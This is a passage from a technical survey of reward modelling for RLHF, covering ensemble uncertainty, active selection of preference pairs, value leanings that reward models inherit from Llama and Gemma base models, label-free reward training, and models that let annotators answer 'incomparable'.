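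On four sets of prompts from RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3.8, or a standard deviation of about two points. The score differences within pairs also varied substantially between heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often two heads ranked a pair in opposite orders, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for the 25 reward models.

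Some of the spread may come from stopping training early. The optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 2,060 steps at a rate of at most 0.00001 could move a weight by only about 0.02, and so the heads may have kept much of the difference between their random starting weights.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to decide how far the language model may move from its starting point. In their version of the KL-constrained problem, the best policy is

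$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. If $\hat R/\beta$ is 4, a response whose score has a variance of 1 gets an extra weight of about 55, and one with a variance of 4 gets only 2.7. Where the heads disagree, the starting model's preferences mostly stand.

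They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. Average rewards were about the same, but a larger reward model scored 5% of the policies trained with this method and 29% of the PPO policies below the starting model. The method makes training safer, but it fills gaps in the comparisons with the starting model's behavior instead of people's preferences.

### Asking people about the pairs that divide the models

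Disagreement between reward models can also help decide which pairs to ask people about next. If every model predicts a 50% preference, people may be evenly split, and another answer would add little. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the existing comparisons don't determine which response people prefer, and one more answer could settle it. A single reward model might predict 50% in both cases.

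Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble's disagreement to select training data from existing human comparisons of summaries. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one the ensemble disagreed on most, up to 4,096 answers in total. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. In a separate test with simulated labels, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and the later experiment with 25 reward models supported that explanation.

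Several teams returned to the idea in 2026, mostly with simulated annotators. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, the prompt goes to the annotator. Otherwise the ensemble labels a pair itself. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method needed 18,300 annotator labels to reach a length-adjusted win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following. The closest earlier method needed 27,300 labels for the same result. In tests with a smaller Llama model, sending the same share of prompts to the annotator at random worked less well.

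The language model trains on the ensemble's labels as well as the annotator's, so it can learn an error the reward models share as if it were a preference. Singhal and colleagues at least keep the ensemble's labels out of its own training, so that it doesn't learn from its own predictions. They also discard ambiguous pairs (when the models agree, those with a predicted preference between 29% and 71%), so the annotator rarely sees pairs that people might call equal.

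Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. It used an ensemble of reward heads to select responses for comparison, but it also updated the reward model and language model continuously, so selecting pairs accounts for only part of the gain. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices between responses.

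Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth judging. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that pairs with the smallest predicted score differences trained better language models than random pairs did, and that pairs with the largest differences trained worse ones. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found nearly the opposite. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference did not clearly improve reward models over random choice, and it produced worse finetuned language models. Choosing pairs that might plausibly have a large quality gap improved both. The team attributes this to a clear gap giving a less noisy signal than a comparison between two similarly strong answers. Yang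 and colleagues used a reward model to label the pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues used a language model.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing comparisons by model disagreement often helped on simulated control tasks when a program supplied consistent labels. With crowdsourced labels, no method did better than the same method with randomly chosen comparisons, and none predicted the labels well. Unlike a program, a person shown the pair that the reward models disagree on most may find the two responses equal or be unable to compare them.

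## The same comparisons on Llama and on Gemma

Most developers build a reward model by taking a public language model, often from Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family, and training it on comparisons that others have collected. Changing only the pretraining seed reversed the ranking of about one in five new pairs. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and training text, and a research group in Oxford has found that reward models built on them disagree in a consistent direction.

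### Every token as an answer

A reward model can score any text, so it can score every possible one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the reply, and sorted the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. The method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. It also ranks a huge number of pairs of answers that annotators are unlikely to have compared.

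The researchers searched ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama.

| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "love" 4.34 | "freedom" 3.36, "Freedom" 3.27, "LOVE" 3.25 |
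| Lowest scores | mostly slurs and words for violence | mostly fragments of computer code |

At the top of the Llama list, "freedom" leads "LOVE" by only 0.11, a predicted preference of 53%. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, even this lead would multiply the optimal policy's odds of answering "freedom" rather than "LOVE" by about 230. In the Gemma-based model, no form of "freedom" has one of the twenty or so highest scores, so "LOVE" leads it by at least 0.70, a predicted preference of at least 67%.

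The 2025 paper attributes the low scores in the Gemma-based model to training for harmlessness and those in the Llama-based model to training for helpfulness. The two models learned from the same comparisons, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses and that training therefore lowers their scores even when they answer a harmless question.

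The team compared the reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among some 7,500 items. The average Kendall correlation between two reward models' rankings of these items was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first and one put "Sports bra" first. The human favourite, "Universe", came 320th on average in the models' rankings. The website's visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample, so some of the gap between people and models may come from how the comparison was made.

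The first search was weak evidence that base models cause such differences. On its own, a shared base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how closely two rankings agreed. Once the regression included leaderboard rank, the coefficient for base model was only 0.05, against 0.69 for rank. Base model and rank are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked highest of the ten, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

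### Agency and communion

The group's second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), replaced hand-picked examples with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The "Big Two" list contains agency words, about achieving individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, about relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

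For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The two families' average rankings were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43), which the paper calls a medium effect. If the rankings were normally distributed with equal spread, a random ranking from the family that ranked a category higher would be above a random ranking from the other family about 61% of the time.

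The split is clearer at the very top of each ranking. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in a Llama-based model.

Results from a second list, which covers five moral concerns, are harder to interpret as values. On the positive questions, words for authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. But only care clearly reversed on the negative questions. Authority words still ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and loyalty and sanctity words still ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones.

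A word may score high as both the best and the worst thing because the base model gives it a high probability. In the 2025 search, Christian and colleagues found that common English words tended to score higher. For the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after they controlled for how positive each word was. They took this as a sign that word probabilities carry over from the base model into the rewards.

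### The same lean before any comparisons

If the lean comes from the base models, it should appear before anyone trains them on comparisons. In the 2026 study, the researchers measured the log probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 Big Two nouns as an answer. All 82 are single tokens in both vocabularies. Agency words again ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma, and the pattern reversed for the negative questions. This happened in both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained to follow requests.

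DPO's implicit reward gives another way to compare two language models. Under mild conditions, with Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Exhaustive token search works on this reward as on any other.

The raw formula gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. A fragment of code with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in Gemma and $10^{-8}$ in Llama has a log ratio of 9.2, while a word with probabilities of 10% and 40% has one of only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

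$$s(x,y)=\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)+\pi_2(y\mid x)}{2}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}.$$

The word now scores 0.35 and the fragment scores less than one ten-millionth. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Of the eight candidate formulas they tested, this one and one other were best at finding those words.

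Among the 85,517 tokens that the vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks that marks bold text. The researchers then compared every pairing of seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

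However, a single token doesn't always show the whole answer. The tokens that Llama favoured most also include "Friend" and "Har", which probably begin "Friendship" and "Harmony", two words that belong with communion.

### Identical training on different base models

To isolate the base model's effect, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the Bradley-Terry loss. The comparisons came from two datasets with no overlap. Skywork's had about 77,000 pairs, and the team took subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Each run went through its data twice. The team saved the model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search with the "greatest thing ever" question.

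In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The rankings of both word groups settled about a third of the way through training. At 16 comparisons a step, this was before the models had gone through the whole dataset once. Both models' scores changed, each moving closer to the other's. Training raised "choice" in the Gemma-based model's ranking and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers". In the Llama-based model's ranking, it raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

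| Comparisons | Base models | Gap in agency and communion after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Llama and Gemma | remained |
| 77,000 (Skywork) | Llama and Gemma | narrowed, then stopped closing |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Llama and Gemma | largely gone |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Qwen against Llama or Gemma | remained |
| 632,000 from mixed sources, then Skywork | Llama and Gemma, with an added regulariser | large |

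The 106,000-pair result is the strongest evidence against the idea that base-model values persist. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but training on more of them made the two reward models more alike. Llama 2's dataset was more than ten times as large, so a reward model trained on that much data might retain little of this lean.

Other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. In the Skywork run, its gap with the others had not narrowed after 106,000 comparisons and may have widened. Christian and colleagues think more data might still close the gap.

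The models in the last row are Generalizable Reward Models, which Rui Yang and colleagues released in 2024. They keep the base model's output layer and add a regulariser that preserves its ability to write text. The regulariser may also preserve the base model's leanings, though nobody has tested this by running the same training without it. The "love" and "freedom" pair from the 2025 search belongs to this series, so ordinary training might have left a weaker contrast between the two.

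Nobody yet knows how the lean carries over into the scores. One plausible explanation is the effect in the length and accuracy example, where a feature's scale determined how much it counted in pairs that nobody had judged. The comparisons in these datasets are mostly between longer replies to ordinary requests, and few probably address whether freedom is greater than love.

### From single words to whole replies

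The group's own training runs used models of only 2 or 3 billion parameters and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the lean. The runs tracked two dimensions of value with a single question, and other differences between base models might take more or less data to remove.

There is little evidence about longer answers. In 2025 the team used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, and the two- and three-token answers it found resembled the one-token ones, such as "LOVE" between asterisks. But the team ran that search only on the small Gemma-based model, so it doesn't show whether Llama and Gemma would differ in the same way. In a 300-word reply, differences in accuracy or clarity might easily outweigh a slight bias towards one kind of word.

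Christian and colleagues expect language models trained against these rewards to pick up the lean, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, but they did not train any to check. The KL penalty would probably not remove the lean if the language model and the reward model share a base, since the penalty keeps the language model close to a starting point with the same lean. Developers have a reason to use the same base for both. *One Bias After Another* cites a finding by RewardBench 2's developers that RLHF works better that way.

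### Is human text a kind of human judgment?

A base model's lean is arguably human evidence, since people wrote most of the text the model learned from, far more than any team of annotators could judge. If nobody has compared two responses, ranking them by what people have written seems better than ranking them at random. Statisticians use prior beliefs similarly, giving them heavy weight when data are scarce and less as data accumulate. The Llama and Gemma runs with 106,000 comparisons fit this pattern.

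Experiments with reward models that learn from web text alone, without human annotators, support this reply. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage in two. For each first half, they treated the real second half as better than the second halves of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons. They trained the model on these comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on large scores.

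After training on 11 million tokens of text, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than before training, with gains of up to 16.1 points on the mathematics questions and 5.4 on the safety questions. These are peak gains during training, chosen using the benchmark's own labels. The overall gain depended heavily on the choice of losing texts, falling to 0.8 points when the researchers split passages only at the ends of sentences. They think the losing texts then came from less closely related passages and were too easy to reject.

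The researchers also used a label-free reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to train two Llama models to solve mathematics problems. The table compares that reward model with the same model before any reward training and with two reward models from Skywork's second series, which were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The figures show the share of correct answers on two sets of test problems, MATH and GSM8K.

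| Source of the reward | Llama 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, no reward training | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, label-free | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

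The label-free reward model performed nearly as well as the two Skywork models, and beat both on GSM8K with the larger Llama. But an untrained reward model, whose final layer was still random, also produced large gains. On MATH, the smaller Llama gained 13.1 points with the untrained model and 15.2 with the label-free one. Most of that improvement must have come from the base model's features or the reinforcement learning procedure, and only about two points from learning which text follows which.

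Fan and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may already be "latent in large text corpora". Their best evidence concerns mathematics, where most people would want the correct answer. It is less relevant to freedom and love, which reasonable people may rank either way or decline to rank.

The differences between base models also limit the reply. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from human writing, yet reward models built on them order responses differently. When two reward models order a pair in opposite ways, at most one can match what most people would choose. The base models differ because their developers selected different text and trained on it differently, so the lean reflects those decisions as well as the views of the people who wrote the text. How often people write a word is also poor evidence of how much they value what it names,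 as the high scores for common words among the "worst" answers suggest.

### Captions with one word changed

Training a reward model without annotators still requires choosing comparisons. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built a reward model for descriptions of images from Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads pictures. They froze all of its weights and trained only a weighted sum of the features in one intermediate layer. The winner in each comparison was a caption from the web and the loser was an altered copy, in which "two brown horses beside a red fence" might have a blue fence instead. They used human labels only to help choose the layer, which scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer in one test.

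With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, this reward model matched human preferences on 72.4% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers then trained two small versions on different parts of the altered captions, one where a separate image-matching model could easily detect the edits and one where it could not. The two versions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, and 72.0% and 78.4% on another benchmark's pairs that test for invented details. Both had the same features and training procedure, so the difference came from the comparisons.

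The same work also repeats the Llama and Gemma experiment within one model family, Qwen3-VL. Two thirds of the altered captions were the same length as the originals, and the rest were about 5% shorter, so the comparisons contained little information about length. Yet longer responses tended to score higher with one size of the model and lower with another. On a set of safety questions where length happened to reveal the correct answer, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 99.8% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 18.7%. In shorter training runs with eight different seeds, the averages were 96.7% and 56.9%, so chance in training doesn't explain the gap.

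### Language models asked about missing preferences

Unlike a reward model, a language model that judges in words could answer that it lacks the information. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would do so: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. Each model received lists of someone's preferences and answered questions that the lists either settled or left open. All four did much worse on the open questions, and in several settings they got almost none of them right.

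Some questions concerned partial orders like the earlier one for four replies, which did not rank A against D. Counting how many replies each one beats would favour A, since D beats none. Gemini and Claude often used shortcuts like this when a pair was unranked, or rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and called pairs incomparable even when a chain of stated preferences connected them.

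Other questions were about bundles of items. If someone ranks four items from first to fourth, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best item, even when it contained only that item and the alternative contained twenty. Their answers seldom stated that this was an assumption. Counting an answer as correct if it did state the assumption barely changed the gap between open and settled questions.

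Offering "not enough information to decide" as an answer option helped on some tasks. For partial orders, it made Gemini better at recognising pairs that the preferences left open, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the preferences settled the question. Examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably fix the problem.

Letting the models write and run programs eliminated the mistakes that long lists had caused on settled questions. Every answer to the open questions about bundles and rankings was still wrong, because the models had written their assumptions into the code.

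## Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

Annotators can report directly that they can't rank two responses if the form offers that answer. The robot and Atari annotators of 2017 had such a button, but the developers discarded the answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping them. In its framework, an annotator can answer that the first response is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The researchers use these answers to learn several rewards for each response, one per objective, such as kindness and accuracy for a chatbot.

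### Utility without completeness

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in the 1940s, had doubts about this axiom. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962. He thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms because it describes real people badly and is hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

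Later theorists, among them Efe Ok in 2002, represented incomplete preferences with a set $U$ of several utility functions. A person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ only if every function agrees:

$$x\succsim y\iff u(x)\ge u(y)\ \text{ for every } u\in U.$$

If some functions favour $x$ and others favour $y$, the two are incomparable. If every function gives them equal values, the person is indifferent.

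Two functions are enough for the earlier example of four replies, in which an annotator put A above B and C above D.

| Utility function | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Both functions put A above B and C above D, but they order the other four pairs in opposite ways. Each function is one of the six completions. Together they rank only the pairs that the annotator ranked. They treat the other four pairs as incomparable, although the annotator never saw three of them, so they suit an annotator who has considered every pair and judged those four incomparable.

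Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a person's choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Someone who is indifferent between two options treats them alike in other comparisons, but someone who cannot compare them may not.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. An annotator might be indecisive in beliefs because they don't know whether a medical claim is true, or in tastes because they can't weigh kindness against accuracy. Drago and colleagues model conflict between objectives, which is closer to indecisiveness in tastes. The "can't tell" answers of 2017 mostly meant a lack of information, so a developer could not simply feed them into the new model.

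### Four scores for each pair

The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each response a separate utility on each of $d$ objectives. Write $\delta_i$ for the first response's lead on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ for the average lead. Each possible answer then has a score:

$$h_{1}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{2}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{=}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\parallel}=\beta+\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}.$$

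The scores stand for "first better", "second better", "equal" and "incomparable". The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

The indifference parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily an annotator calls two responses equal, and the incomparability parameter $\beta$ sets a baseline for "incomparable". The conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ sets how much more likely that answer becomes when the leads differ between objectives. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answers, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

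The table gives the probabilities for two objectives with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Lead on the two objectives | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 72.6% | 1.3% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| (2, 0) | 30.7% | 4.2% | 18.6% | 46.5% |
| (2, −2) | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 82.3% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |

In the third row, the first response is much better on one objective and much worse on the other, and the annotator calls the pair incomparable 82% of the time. In the last row, the responses match on both objectives, and "equal" is the most likely answer. The leads add up to zero in both rows, so a standard reward model that scored each response by summing the two objectives would give the first response a 50% chance of being preferred in both.

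The second row shows a flaw. The first response dominates the second, because it is better on one objective and no worse on the other, yet "incomparable" is the most likely answer. The score for that answer depends on how unequal the leads are, not on whether they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, a clear preference is always more likely than "incomparable" in such cases if $\gamma$ is below about 0.71. At $\gamma=0.5$, the second row changes to 40% for "first better" and 30% for "incomparable", while "incomparable" remains the most likely answer for (2, −2), at 53%. With three objectives, $\gamma$ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to guarantee that both dominance and conflict are handled correctly. With four or more, no value guarantees this.

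The model also rules out circular preferences, because the odds of "first better" against "second better" depend only on the sum of the leads. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which incomplete and circular preferences appeared together. It adds that nobody has yet tested a model of such choices that allows both.

### The loss has more than one valley

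Drago and colleagues set out which of four possible answers any model should make most likely in three cases. If one response leads by the same large amount on every objective, the answer should be that it is better. If the responses are nearly identical on every objective, the answer should be "equal". If the leads are equally large but some favor one response and some the other, the answer should be "incomparable".

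They then prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss. A convex function has no hump between two low points, so a learning algorithm that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest value. If an annotator calls a pair incomparable and its leads are $(x,-x)$, the loss on that answer with the parameters in the table is 0.20 at $x=-2$, 1.54 at $x=0$ and 0.20 at $x=2$. The hump exists because the annotator's answer doesn't show which response is better on which objective.

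The general proof also rules out a flat curve, where the chance of "incomparable" stays the same along this line. Convexity would then force the chances of the other three answers to stay constant too, so "equal" could not be the most likely answer in the middle and less likely than another answer at both ends.

Training can therefore stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a better solution exists elsewhere. The researchers bound the resulting error for a model whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. One part of the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. The other part is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and no amount of data removes it. With two objectives, developers can avoid the second part by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex ones and solving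 each. Finding an efficient method for three objectives is still an open problem.

This drawback matters less for neural reward models. Their loss is non-convex in the network's weights even with ordinary preference labels, and developers train them anyway.

### What the answers cannot identify

Developers also have to choose the number of objectives in advance. The answer probabilities for each pair depend only on the sum of the leads and their spread, and many sets of objectives produce the same sum and spread.

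Suppose one response leads another by (3, 0, 0) on three objectives, and in a second case the leads are (−1, 2, 2). Both sets of leads add up to 3 and have the same spread. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$, an annotator in either case answers "first better" 46% of the time and "incomparable" 35% of the time, even though the first response is at least as good on every objective only in the first case. In the second, it is worse on one. One can transform every pair in a dataset in this way without changing the probability of any answer, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help tell the two cases apart.

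With two objectives, the comparisons identify each objective except for its label and one unknown scale. Without that scale, dominance and conflict can be impossible to tell apart. For example, leads of (3, 1) with $\gamma=0.6$, a case of dominance, produce the same answers as leads of (5, −1) with $\gamma=0.2$, a case of conflict. To distinguish them, developers would have to know how sensitive the annotator is to conflict.

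Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can identify only a small number of objectives, however capable the model is. Other researchers have avoided this problem by collecting a separate judgment on each objective, or by telling annotators how heavily to weigh each objective before they start comparing responses. Both methods give annotators more work.

### What still holds for the learned policies

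Despite this ambiguity, the sum of the objectives is always identifiable, so a policy that is best for the learned sum is also best for the true sum.

Other policies come from giving the objectives unequal weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Provided that the learned model reproduces the annotator's answer probabilities, and that developers do not set $\gamma$ too low, the following results hold:

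- With any number of objectives, weights close enough to equal give policies that are Pareto optimal for the true objectives.
- With two objectives, whatever weights developers use, the best policy for the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones.
- With three objectives and very unequal weights, a policy may fall short of Pareto optimality, but only by a limited amount. If developers know $\gamma$ exactly, no alternative can beat it on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range that any objective has.

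Developers who do not know $\gamma$ can choose a value that is certainly high enough, but they will then find fewer of the possible trade-offs. If they set $\gamma$ to twice its true value in a problem with two objectives, putting all the weight on one learned objective is the same as weighting the true ones 75 to 25, so they would miss every policy that favours one objective more strongly.

The paper's only experiment is an illustration on a 25-cell grid, where an agent moves for 20 steps. One objective rewards reaching the bottom-right corner and the other rewards staying near the top row. A program generated 5,000 comparisons from the multi-objective model itself, and the researchers gave the learner the true value of $\gamma$. Over ten runs, the learner recovered both objectives well. When the researchers added a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles, part of the obstacle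 penalty showed up in the other two learned rewards. The learned reward for the top row also included a bonus for the bottom-right corner. This matches the theory, but no people took part, and the simulated annotator followed the model's assumptions exactly.

### How people use the option

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people who compare chatbot replies can use "equal" and "incomparable" consistently. The nearest evidence comes from research on other kinds of decisions.

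In *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* (2012), Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues had people compare pairs of options in which each was better on some criterion. Some participants could answer "incomparable", and others could only state a preference or indifference. When the opposing advantages were large, the first group called more pairs incomparable, while the second group said they were indifferent more often.

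If annotators of chatbot replies behave similarly, some of the ties in preference datasets are really conflicts. Labeling these conflicts half-and-half would pull together the scores of two replies that people find very different. The finding also supports the new model's basic idea that larger opposing leads make "incomparable" more likely.

When people are forced to name a winner, their answers can depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews experiments in which people either chose between two options, such as two programmes for a polluted beach, or filled in a missing figure to make the two options equally good. The two methods gave systematically different preferences, which suggests that some people had no clear preference to report.

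*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they are allowed not to choose. The researchers showed people every set of two or more headsets that can be formed from five models, 26 sets in all. One group had to choose from every set. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", at a possible cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. A questionnaire measured how indecisive each person was. The next table combines the two experiments and shows the share of people whose own choices never contradicted each other.

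| Participants | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everyone | 57% of 128 | 71% of 154 |
| least indecisive third | 70% of 40 | 72% of 57 |
| most indecisive third | 47% of 49 | 78% of 49 |

The whole difference seems to come from indecisive people, which fits the idea that forcing them to choose makes them guess. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who passed the same test. That left 57% for the forced group and 61% for the group that could defer, a much smaller gap. In a third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets, the two groups were about equally consistent overall.

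About a third of the people who were free to defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the sets. Some people deferred even when there was nothing to compare. The first experiment included sets with only one headset, and 58 people deferred on at least one of them. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis and kept 86 others from the same group. OpenAI's WebGPT team had a similar worry when it withdrew the flags that let annotators skip a comparison.

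These participants could not show through their choices alone whether they were indifferent or undecided. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, designed an experiment that could distinguish the two. It presented 273 people with 50 sets of gift cards and let them choose more than one item from each. Some could also pay a small amount to avoid choosing. Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that came closest to explaining each person's choices.

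Ordinary utility maximisation fit best for 34% of participants, and models with incomplete preferences fit best for 22%. None of the models fit the other 44% well. Among those with incomplete preferences, nearly two thirds showed indifference between some options and indecision between others. That is about one participant in seven, so it is possible to tell indifference from indecision in practice, but only for a minority and only after many choices per person, and annotators seldom judge the same few replies dozens of times.

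An easier check for chatbot data would be to correct a typing error in one of two replies and ask annotators to compare them again. Only annotators who had found the replies equal should reliably prefer the corrected one.

### A system has to send something

A developer could object that none of this helps a chatbot, which has to send one reply even when the best two are incomparable, and that forcing annotators to choose at least gives it a way to pick one.

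But a system can choose a reply that no one ranked first. The economist Amartya Sen argued that when preferences are incomplete, a rational person picks any option that no other option beats. Among the four replies, that rules out B and D, so the chatbot may send A or C. Gerasimou contrasts this rule with a stricter one, under which a person chooses only if one option is at least as good as all the others and otherwise defers. A chatbot can sometimes defer too, by asking what the user cares about or showing both replies.

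People also choose between options they cannot rank. In *Difficult Decisions*, people whose behaviour suggested incomplete preferences were more likely to randomise deliberately. The headset experiments recorded hesitation and choice separately. At the end, everyone had to choose from one randomly selected set, even if they had deferred on it earlier.

The harm comes from recording an arbitrary choice as a preference. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and a coin flip decides that A beats C. Once the developers add that result to the training data, any consistent ranking must put A above D, although no annotator compared them. If the coin had landed the other way, C would have to rank above B.

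In an example from Gerasimou, Anna prefers planting trees to building a playground, while Basel and Cora find the two equally good. If each has to vote for one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to choose the playground. It then wins by two votes to one, though nobody prefers it.

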